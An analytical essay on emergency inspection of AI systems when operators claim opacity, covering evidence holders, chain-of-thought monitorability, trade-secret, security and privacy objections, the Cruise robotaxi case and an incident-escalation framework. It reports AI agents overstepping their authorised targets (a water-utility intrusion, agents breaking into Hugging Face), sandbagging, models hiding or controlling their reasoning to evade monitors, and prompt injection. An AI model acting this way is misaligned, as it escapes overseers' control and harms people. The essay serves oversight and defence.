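# Inspecting opaque AI systems when credible signals point to imminent large-scale harm

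## The problem and the basic terms

Emergency inspection of an AI system is an examination of the system, its records or its staff by someone the operator does not control, when evidence points to large-scale harm in the near future. The operator is the company that develops or deploys the system and can grant or refuse access to it. Operators may refuse because the system is a trade secret, because access could create a security risk or expose users' private data, or because the system's workings are too complex for anyone to explain. An opacity claim is a statement, on any of these grounds, that outsiders cannot or must not examine the system. Such a claim often deserves respect in ordinary times, but it is hard to say what evidence of danger should override it, who should decide, and how little an inspector can examine and still answer the urgent question.

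A credible signal is evidence that raises the probability of serious harm enough to justify asking for access. Harm is imminent when ordinary procedure would take too long to prevent it. Imminence therefore depends on how long the procedure takes as well as how soon the harm is expected, so a harm three weeks away is imminent if a court order takes two months.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the broader problem that a government that acts before the evidence is strong may impose useless rules, while one that waits may allow serious harm.

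### An invented example

In this invented case, two water utilities that together supply about 400,000 people report intrusions within a day of each other. At both, an intruder has entered the office network and is trying passwords on the interface staff use to control the pumps and chlorine dosing. No password has worked yet, and the water is normal. Both utilities' network records lead to one company, which runs AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) for paying customers. The company trained the underlying model itself, rents its servers from a cloud host and keeps its logs for 30 days. It confirms that the network addresses belong to its service but declines to help further, saying that its logs are confidential and that nobody can explain its model.

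People outside the company cannot tell what has happened. A customer may have ordered the attack. Someone may have hijacked an innocent customer's agents by planting instructions in a web page the agents read. Or the agents may have carried out the intrusion while doing some other task, without any human intending it. The answer matters because suspending one account could end an attack by one customer but would do little about a fault in a model that every customer's agents share.

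Real events come fairly close to this. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert for the water sector, describes a January 2026 attack on a Mexican utility. An unknown attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude. Claude wrote a 17,000-line script and identified an industrial control interface as a valuable target, although the attacker had not asked for one. The AI then recommended and ran password attempts against the interface. They failed, but the attacker had gone from the office network to the edge of the control system within hours. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that US agencies have since warned of AI-generated malware aimed at the controllers that run pumps. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*,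 the FBI added on December 5, 2026, that intruders had been using AI tools against critical infrastructure since at least October, with little human involvement.

### What there is to inspect, and who holds it

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so companies guard them closely. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

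An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by software that passes instructions and results back and forth. Its logs record these exchanges. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that logs include the user's prompts, the web pages and other material that reached the model, the intermediate text in which the model works through a problem, and its actions, all with timestamps and identifiers. The paper cautions that the intermediate text does not always match the computation that produced the action.

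In the water example, when the company says that nobody can explain its model, it is talking about the weights. That is not a reason to refuse a request for the logs, which are largely readable text and could show whether a customer typed an order to attack the utilities.

No single party has the whole picture.

| Party | Evidence it is likely to hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, history of model versions | Events on the victim's machines |
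| Deployer | Prompts, service logs, records of the agents' tool use | Weights and training data, if another firm made the model |
| Cloud host | Server records, and stored prompts and outputs where its terms allow | The developer's training records |
| Victim | Network traffic, source addresses, altered files | The account and the model behind the attack |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates how this division affects an investigation, using a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer has white-box access, meaning that it can examine and run tests on the model's weights and internal computations. It also holds the training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs but no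 weights, an intermediate level called grey-box access, and reaches a medium-confidence account of the pathway. The regulator has black-box access, meaning that it can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, so it can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why. By then the developer has also updated the model, so the regulator is testing a different system from the one that did the harm.

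Victims face a further problem, which *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the attribution gap. The victim sees the attack but not the name of the account behind it. The company that hosts the model has that name in its logs but cannot easily find the right session among so many. The water utilities are better placed than most victims because their records at least lead to a company.

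Cloud hosting complicates inspection because customers never have physical custody of the machines. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists this as a standing limit on how deeply a cloud customer can investigate, along with infrastructure the customer cannot see into. The data a host holds can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, anyone using the model through Amazon's Bedrock service had to let Amazon send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days. Under the current terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps that traffic itself for up to 30 days and does not share it with the model's developer. An inspector seeking this data would now have to ask Amazon instead of Anthropic.

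### Audit, evaluation, inspection and halt

People use these words loosely, and an operator under pressure can offer one of them as a substitute for another.

An audit checks whether an organisation's claims are accurate and whether it meets a standard. It has an agreed scope and usually a schedule, and it provides assurance. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to include reviews after serious incidents, which would make audits more like inspections, but an auditor still needs a claim or a standard to check against. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In the water example, an evaluation could establish that the model is able to break into a pump controller, but not who set it to work on Tuesday night. The measurement may also be inaccurate if the model is "sandbagging", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as performing below its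 real ability on a test, potentially to avoid scrutiny or restrictions.

An emergency inspection is narrower than an audit and has a deadline. Inspectors are trying to answer a question about a particular danger (which account, which fault, who else is at risk), and the answer is useful only if it comes while someone can still act on it. They may have to accept a probable answer the same day, whereas forensic work of the sort that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe reconstructs an incident afterwards to a standard that can survive a challenge in court.

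A halt stops or restricts a system, whether or not anyone has inspected it. Perez (2026) opens *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to interrupt machines, with two halts that, as far as the public record shows, happened without a prior outside examination of the operator. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government directive, and in July the AI-hosting company Hugging Face cut off an intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. Inspectors can also examine a system without halting it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed placing government inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as in nuclear power, where resident inspectors work in plants that keep generating electricity.

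Halting first makes sense when the harm is spreading faster than an inspector can work and the halt is easy to reverse. The water case seems to meet both conditions, at least at the start. The utilities can disconnect their control interfaces from the office network, and the company can suspend the agents sending the traffic. But Perez points out that stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere, and losing one account would barely affect an attacker with accounts at several companies.

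A careless halt can also destroy the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the traces of an AI system by how fast they vanish. The contents of the processors' memory go first, within or between requests. The full text the model was processing goes next, unless someone logged it. Logs last longer, and weights and training data last longest. A sensible halt therefore begins with an instruction to copy the logs, save whatever the agents are working on and record the exact model version. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping and none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

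Inspecting before halting is most justified when a halt would be dangerous or when nobody knows what to halt. If the same company's agents also dispatched ambulances, switching off the whole service to protect two utilities could kill people, so it would be worth taking an hour to find the responsible account first. When the signal is weak and the system is widely used, inspection alone may be the right response, with a halt still available if needed.

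### The argument for emergency inspection

The case for a power to inspect over the operator's objection rests on five premises:

1. Some large-scale harms from AI come with warning signs.
2. The operator holds most of the evidence that could confirm or dispel the warning.
3. The operator has an interest in continued operation, so its own assurance is not enough.
4. An inspection can change the outcome in time.
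5. The inspection costs less than the harm it may prevent.

If all five hold in a given case, somebody independent should be able to look.

The Mexican intrusion supports the premise that warning signs precede harm, since the attacker's failed attempts on the control interface came before any physical damage. For more exotic dangers, Somani and colleagues point to signs such as deception and autonomous replication in advanced models, but they report that experts disagree about which signs matter most. People may therefore not recognise the warning signs of a real disaster until after it happens.

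Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the material best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to reach. But the operator may not have kept it either. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system OpenAI was testing in August that sends the company a narrow safety signal while prompts and responses stay on the customer's machines or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic chose to require 30 days' retention for its strongest models and acknowledged that it could lose business as a result. Even so, Anthropic's *Covered Models* now offers eligible customers a temporary exemption, ahead of a scheme that will let them hold the data in their own cloud. These arrangements weaken the premise that the operator holds the evidence, but the argument for inspection still stands. Where a customer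 or host has the logs, the inspector needs authority over that party as well, and where nobody has them, the inspection will have to rely on poorer evidence.

The operator has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who compete on speed and market position while judging whether their own systems are safe enough to release, and whose safety staff face pressure to approve releases early. Operators do sometimes stop without being asked. OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it had paused some training over safety concerns, though a pause in training leaves existing products on sale. The premise requires only that the conflict exists, because an outsider cannot tell from an operator's refusal whether that conflict influenced the decision.

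The argument is weakest on timing. By Perez's account, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's defenders stopped the July intrusion to trace it to its own agents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the later outside investigation took three researchers six days. An attacker who needs only hours will have finished before inspectors working at that pace can report, and a halt may be the only measure that helps. However, Chocron and colleagues show that some questions can be answered quickly. In their method, an authorised body plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the model to search a short stretch of its logs for that phrase. Exact phrases gave near-perfect detection when nobody was trying to evade them. Against an adversary who rewrites incoming text, the researchers hide the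 signal in content that the agent needs for its task. For example, a water utility could put the name of a nonexistent pump on a page the intruder is reading, and the company's log search could soon identify an account to suspend.

How much harm an inspection does depends heavily on what the inspector asks to see. Goyal and colleagues note that access can expose trade secrets and personal data, and that outsiders have used even ordinary black-box access to extract training data and imitate a model. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. False alarms are a more serious problem. Most of the feared harms may never come, so many needless inspections could together do more harm than the one that mattered prevents. This is a strong objection to handing over the company's model weights each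 time a utility reports a suspicious login, but a much weaker one to searching ten minutes of logs for the name of an imaginary pump.

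## What operators mean when they say a system is opaque

The AI company in the water example cited confidential logs and a model that nobody can explain. Both are opacity claims. The company could choose to open its logs, but it can't make the model explainable just by deciding to.

Jenna Burrell's widely cited 2016 paper, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, divides the opacity of machine-learning systems into three forms. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies and institutions. The second arises because most people cannot read code. The third arises because some systems combine so many variables that even an expert with the code may be unable to follow how an input became an output.

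Burrell's main examples were a handwriting recogniser and a spam filter. Unlike a member of the public puzzled by either, an emergency inspector can bring an engineer, so inability to read code matters little. Deliberate secrecy needs to be divided by motive. An operator might keep the same log secret to protect its profits, to keep attackers out, to protect its customers or because a government has classified the work, and each reason calls for a different answer. Together with complexity, these make five kinds of opacity claim. An operator needs further premises to justify refusing access on any of these grounds, and most of the problems are in those premises.

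### Complexity

The argument from complexity is roughly that an inspector looks for reasons, and nobody can translate a model's billions of weights into reasons. On this argument, an inspection would find nothing useful, so the operator may decline it.

The premise about weights is largely true at present, but the one about what the inspector wants is often false. In the water case, the inspector wants an account name from the logs. Even when the question is why a model did something, complexity limits what an inspector will learn but is no reason to refuse entry. Fire investigators also enter burnt buildings without knowing whether they will find the cause.

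A company that says it cannot explain its model cannot also offer its own understanding of the model as proof of safety. It can offer test results, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 and called its most aligned model. One test, which the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but six days after the release the company amended OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside the limitations of its monitoring. An inspector could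 reasonably ask to see the tests.

A better version of the objection is that inspectors will misread what they find. The model's own written reasoning is the evidence most likely to mislead them.

### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

A model can do only so much in one step of computation. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model working on a hard problem writes down intermediate results and reads them back in as input for the next step. These notes, called its chain of thought, would be very useful to an inspector. If the agent at the water utilities had written that its user wanted control of the chlorine dosing, the question of human intent would be nearly settled.

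*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates two properties of such notes. Notes are faithful if they reflect the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use them to catch the behaviour of concern. If a model omitted its real reason for choosing a target but wrote out the command it was about to run, its notes would be unfaithful but very useful. Readers can also miss things in the notes even when the model needs those notes to do the task, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

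Inspectors have some grounds for confidence in a model's written reasoning. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), standard models can do so little sequential work internally that complex tasks force them to put their reasoning into words. Models have also been bad at deliberately altering that reasoning. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks and told them to change their reasoning text in some way, such as by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

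Both grounds have since weakened. Forkast, citing the system card, reports that Astra scored 60.9% for control over its reasoning text, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study found that the company's models, from GPT-5 to Astra, increasingly solve hard problems without detailed notes. The researchers attributed this to greater ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing costs. They also found that, in some tests, models with more control over their notes were no better at evading a monitor, so a high score is only an indirect sign of danger.

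Some models do part of their reasoning without readable text. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes one kind, the "continuous thought" model. An ordinary reasoning model turns its internal state into a word at each step and continues from the words. A continuous thought model instead feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, directly into the next step. Those numbers have no inherent meaning as text.

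How much of their reasoning commercial models do out of human view is disputed. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking this way, and Forkast attributes the change to a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim recounts that before the launch, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said such a change, if the reports were true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* relays OpenAI's reply, which denies that Astra's reasoning has moved into a hidden layer. The company says that Astra writes its reasoning out less often than earlier models did, and that this was not a goal.

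Either account has a similar practical effect for an inspector. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra succeeds half the time, without writing down any reasoning, on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. Picking out a promising control interface on an unfamiliar network might well be within that limit. The inspector would then find the password attempts in the logs but no explanation of why the agent made them.

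The attempts themselves would still be there, because an agent has to send a command to do anything outside the model. The model's internal computations may also reveal more than its notes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites one study that predicted misaligned behaviour more reliably from a model's internal activity than from its text. In another, a researcher detected bad reasoning inside a deliberately compromised continuous thought model whose output looked harmless. Such work needs white-box access, and *Beyond Training* (2026) classes this kind of monitoring as research-stage. But if written reasoning becomes less informative, inspectors will have more reason to ask for deep access, even though an operator citing complexity is trying to show that they have less.

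Some of the opacity also comes from company policy. *Beyond Training* found that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a safety measure. Google displays the full text in one of its consoles but withholds it from customers' programs, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. An inspector working from a customer's logs may therefore have only a summary, while the developer has the original. If the developer refuses to release the original, its reason is secrecy or security rather than opacity, and it should have to defend the refusal on that basis.

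### Trade secrets

A company's model designs and training methods can be very valuable as long as its competitors don't have them. To justify refusing an inspection for this reason, the operator must also claim that showing the material to an inspector would destroy its secrecy and that the inspection cannot succeed without the material.

Some AI companies have shown secrets to outsiders, which counts against the claim that showing a secret destroys it. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they use those models themselves. METR then published the unfavourable conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without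 human knowledge, on a small scale. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to protect more sensitive material. Part of the inspection team can read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system can summarise documents too sensitive to share. The public can receive a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one.

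Operators can fairly reply that the companies let METR in voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues observe that such access usually rests on one-off contracts, with the developer having a large say over timing, scope and publication. An emergency inspector might arrive with none of that settled. A confidentiality agreement lets a company sue after a leak, but a competitor would still know the leaked training method, and a good inspector is the sort of engineer a competitor might hire the next year. These concerns are valid, and they are a reason to vet inspectors, agree terms and fix cooling-off periods before anything goes wrong. An operator that declined the chance to make those arrangements has a much weaker complaint about being rushed.

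The other premise, that the inspection needs the secret, is also often false. In the water example, the AI company's training methods would not identify the account behind the attack, so the company could keep them secret and still give the inspector what is needed. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold irrelevant material. The case is harder when the fault lies in the training itself, because the secret is then the evidence. The operator can fairly insist on the strictest safeguards for handling it, but refusing to disclose it would put the secret's commercial value above the danger.

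Companies also withhold information that is hard to call a trade secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices and pre-release testing. Releasing a record of failed safety tests might teach competitors a little, but it is more likely to embarrass the company.

### Security

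The security argument deserves more respect because the theft it warns of would harm the public as well as the company. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the operator's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Every additional person or computer with access gives a thief another way in. An inspection could therefore cause more harm than it was meant to prevent.

The risk also accumulates. If each inspection independently carried a 1% chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak after 50 inspections would be 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. The 1% is invented, but operators are right to consider the number of inspections as well as the risk of each one, particularly if most alarms turn out to be false.

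There is recent evidence that inspectors can be a weak point. In August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its own systems. In one, in March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app controlling them, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and got the key METR used to pay for public models by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing, and because the model developer had donated the credits, so no bill alerted it.

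The May attack was more worrying for the companies that share secrets with METR. After a tip-off, METR watched attackers use agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and try to trick its staff. The attackers may have wanted access to frontier models. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that would have let an outsider read unpublished results. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly put some outputs from sensitive models in it. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had also briefly probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or took any private data.

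METR had a security certification and kept its partners' secrets behind internal barriers, yet some sensitive material still ended up in the wrong place. A government office assembling a team overnight would probably do worse. But the only theft METR confirmed was of access to models that anyone can buy, and an outside security firm validated its findings on the March attack. METR has an interest in being trusted, though, and it made minor wording changes after showing the post to some of the AI companies it works with.

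In both incidents, the weakness was in what the inspecting organisation kept on machines outside the operator's control. Inspectors avoid that risk if they work in the operator's offices, on its equipment, and take nothing away, though they must then rely on equipment the operator controls. An operator worried about theft can therefore insist that its weights stay where they are. To refuse a supervised visit as well, it would need to show that letting a few vetted people read logs in its own building adds a serious danger, when its own staff can already read them.

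Security does justify one kind of outright refusal. A thief could pose as an inspector with an urgent demand for access, so an operator should admit nobody until it has confirmed the inspectors' identity and authority through a contact it already knows. This should take minutes if the contact details are on file, but may take days if they are not.

### Users' privacy

Chat logs can contain medical questions, legal problems and business plans that users didn't expect an official to read. An operator that hands them over merely because someone asked may be breaking the law or its contracts. Handing over logs too easily also teaches customers to hide what they are doing or switch to a service that keeps no logs.

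Privacy justifies a refusal, though, only if the inspector cannot answer the question without reading the private material of unrelated people. The water case doesn't meet that condition. The inspector needs the sessions that contacted two utilities' networks on particular nights. The company can search for those itself, or use the planted-phrase method that Chocron and colleagues tested, and disclose only the matches, so the inspector doesn't read other customers' conversations.

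If the operator's lawyers need a legal order before releasing even those sessions, the solution is to obtain a valid one quickly, which removes that objection. The privacy interest also belongs to the users, and the operator protects it on their behalf. It would be odd for a company that scans the same conversations for its own purposes to say that nobody may look at them in an emergency.

An operator's privacy objection is strongest when nobody can narrow the inspector's request. An inspector who asks for a month of everyone's conversations in the hope of finding something suspicious is proposing mass surveillance, and the operator is right to resist until the inspector has a more specific question. Strong encryption is a different problem, because an operator that cannot read its customers' data has nothing readable to hand over, and the inspector has to approach the customers instead.

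### Classified work

A government may use a model for military or intelligence work and classify the records. The operator's staff could then commit a crime by showing them to an inspector without clearance. This is the only opacity claim where the operator may have no choice about withholding the records. A general promise of confidentiality does not help, because only the government can authorise the disclosure.

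To justify a complete refusal, the operator would also have to claim that no suitable inspector could obtain clearance and that the secret part of the work cannot be separated from the rest. A government can solve the clearance problem by clearing a few technically able inspectors before an emergency. Whether the secret work can be separated depends on the system. If the AI company in the water example also served a defence ministry, only the ministry's sessions would be classified, and the attack might have come from an ordinary customer's session.

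Inspection is hard to arrange when the danger arises inside the classified work, because the government decides who may inspect and its own use of the system may have caused the danger. A ministry in that position has the same conflict of interest that makes a company's assurance insufficient. A cleared inspector who answers to that ministry's minister would satisfy the secrecy rules but add little independence, so the inspector needs to come from outside that chain of command.

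### Cruise in October 2023

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows how much an operator can keep from regulators without making any of these five claims. Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in the city. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued three weeks after the accident, describes what happened. On the evening of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again.

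Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. According to the findings Cruise published, more than 100 employees, including people who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the October 3 meetings with regulators. The California DMV wrote that the video it saw at its meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the longer video on October 13.

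The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport in the state, had a similar experience, described in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). A Cruise employee called the commission on October 3 and said the car had stopped immediately. The commission asked for video on October 5 and received all of it on October 19. On October 24, Cruise announced on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video.

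Federal regulators had the video sooner, but the written reports they received were misleading. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise tried to show the video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by videoconference, and the part showing the dragging failed to play. Cruise sent a copy the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report that day and out of another ten days after the accident.

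Cruise disputed the accusation of concealment. Its spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which had also been at the meeting, supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise paid to review its conduct, concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it in three meetings, and that staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself". The firm was severely critical of Cruise's leadership but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The innocent explanation is plausible for the meetings but harder to accept for the written reports, because Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation.

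| Authority | Consequence for Cruise | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Immediate suspension of its permit for driverless service | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
| U.S. Attorney's Office | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | False record in a federal investigation |

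Cruise had first offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000. In January 2024 the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, the maximum allowed according to Claims Journal (2024), and the company eventually paid that amount. The three sums come to about $2.1 million, which is little for a company of that kind. The suspension probably hurt more, since it stopped the driverless service at once, had no end date, and could not be lifted until Cruise satisfied the DMV that it had corrected the faults. Cruise then paused its operations nationwide, and its chief executive left.

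This case involved both complexity and trade secrets, but neither would have justified holding back the video. Anyone could see from the 45-second video that the car had moved, but it took an engineering firm, Exponent, to establish why. Exponent found that the software had misread the collision as a side impact and that a mapping error had hidden that the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published that analysis with the confidential business information removed.

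The state commission also maintained that a company can mislead it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. That rule suits an emergency, when there is no time to investigate motives. It matters for opacity claims because the usual concessions to secrecy and security (summaries, redactions and supervised viewing) leave the operator some control over what the inspector sees. An inspector who agrees to them should still choose which records to examine, have the operator preserve the complete originals, and ask it to state in writing whether it knows of anything important that the inspector has not seen.

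## What makes a warning credible

Regulators in the Cruise case knew that an accident had happened, but a warning about an AI system may arrive before any visible damage. The official who receives it has to judge whether it is true and whether the problem it describes is likely to cause serious harm. A warning can be true without mattering much. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of a flaw. Nobody denied that the flaw existed, and most of the dispute was about how serious it was.

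### Who can raise the alarm

The operator usually sees trouble first, but *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI developers have the least institutional incentive to report it. When an operator does report its own fault, it acts against its own interest, which is a reason to believe the report. The bigger risk is that it says nothing or understates the problem, partly because it cannot see what happens once an output leaves its systems. An operator could also misrepresent the problem, for instance by describing its own mistake as a sophisticated foreign attack.

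Employees can see what their company leaves out of its reports. Any Cruise employee who knew about the dragging could have told the DMV. But an employee who knows only one team's work may suspect a cover-up when another team is already fixing the problem. A person with a grudge can invent a story, and an outsider can forge an internal memo. Laws that protect whistleblowers help because they make employees more willing to give their names, and an official can question a named employee much more easily than the sender of an anonymous message.

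Victims see effects, such as password attempts or altered files, and are often wrong about the cause. A network address shows only where the traffic last came from. Someone who wanted an AI company shut down for a day could rent its agents and use them to make deliberately clumsy attacks on two water utilities. The utilities' honest reports would then give a false impression. A victim that never changed a default password may also have a reason to blame advanced AI rather than admit the mistake.

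Outside evaluators can repeat a test in front of a sceptic, which other sources of warnings can't easily do. Their typical mistake is to show that a model can do something alarming without checking whether older models or ordinary software can do it too. An evaluator may also be a competitor or want publicity, and might report one alarming result while leaving out hundreds of dull ones. Some good warnings have no formal reporting channel. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws.

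A cloud host can see accounts, payments and computing load across many customers, so it might notice something no single customer could, such as one person opening 300 accounts. It knows much less about what the computing is for. Heavy legitimate use can look like theft, and theft can look like legitimate use, as METR found when it failed to notice that its own credits had been stolen. A host can also exaggerate what it sees, and sometimes has a motive to, because some hosts compete with the companies they host. If someone steals a customer's password and misuses the account, an innocent customer can look guilty.

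Intelligence agencies can watch attackers directly. Gomez and colleagues studied a set of influence campaigns, funded by Russian military intelligence, that intelligence analysis, journalism and independent media audits had uncovered. They concluded that even complete data sharing between AI developers would not have revealed the pattern. But outsiders can't check intelligence. A foreign service may have planted it, and a government with a political reason for acting against a company can cite a secret finding.

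### Warnings that come before harm

A precursor is an event that makes serious harm possible or more likely, such as the theft of a model's weights or a successful bypass of its safeguards. Once harm such as contaminated water or a patient's death is confirmed, it is too late to prevent it.

Gomez and colleagues argue that acting on a precursor is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the event and its consequences. They cite as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

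Not every precursor warrants the emergency response that a single case of smallpox would. Stolen model weights probably do, since nobody can undo the theft. A bypass of a model's safeguards may give a user anything from a rude joke to help with a weapon, and the operator can often fix it within days. Proof that a bypass exists is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone has tested what it lets users do.

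### A framework for escalating AI incidents

The same researchers designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They began with 27 considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and the emergency rules of older fields such as public health, finance and cybersecurity, and favoured those that several of these sources shared. They merged nine of the 27 into others and dropped another nine, including intent, because responders can rarely establish it early on. In the water utilities case, this means an official can treat the intrusion as serious before anyone knows whether a human ordered it.

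The remaining considerations became eight criteria, which an assessor applies roughly in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes up immediately, without any confirmed harm.
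4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems may share?

The possible results are "escalate" (countries should coordinate a response), "alert" (they should share information or offer help), and "discard". The team then applied the procedure to ten documented incidents, asking at each point what evidence would have been available and whether different facts would have changed the result.

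| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked espionage using Anthropic's coding agent; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; the Russian-funded influence campaigns; a Russian-linked network's seeding of AI training data with disinformation |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
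| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI cause, such as the espionage. The deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified only after the assessors pooled many small cases. Even then, neither reached level 4 in any category of harm on the scale's quantified descriptions, so the decision to escalate them seems to have depended on judgement. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently.

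The school shooting shows a limit of using this procedure for inspections. The procedure excluded the case because AI had not caused the violence, although OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's conversations. An official deciding whether to ask for access also needs to consider whether the operator holds evidence that could prevent harm, whatever its cause. The exercise was also not designed to measure how many trivial or invented incidents would meet the criteria for escalation, which matters a great deal when escalation leads to an inspection.

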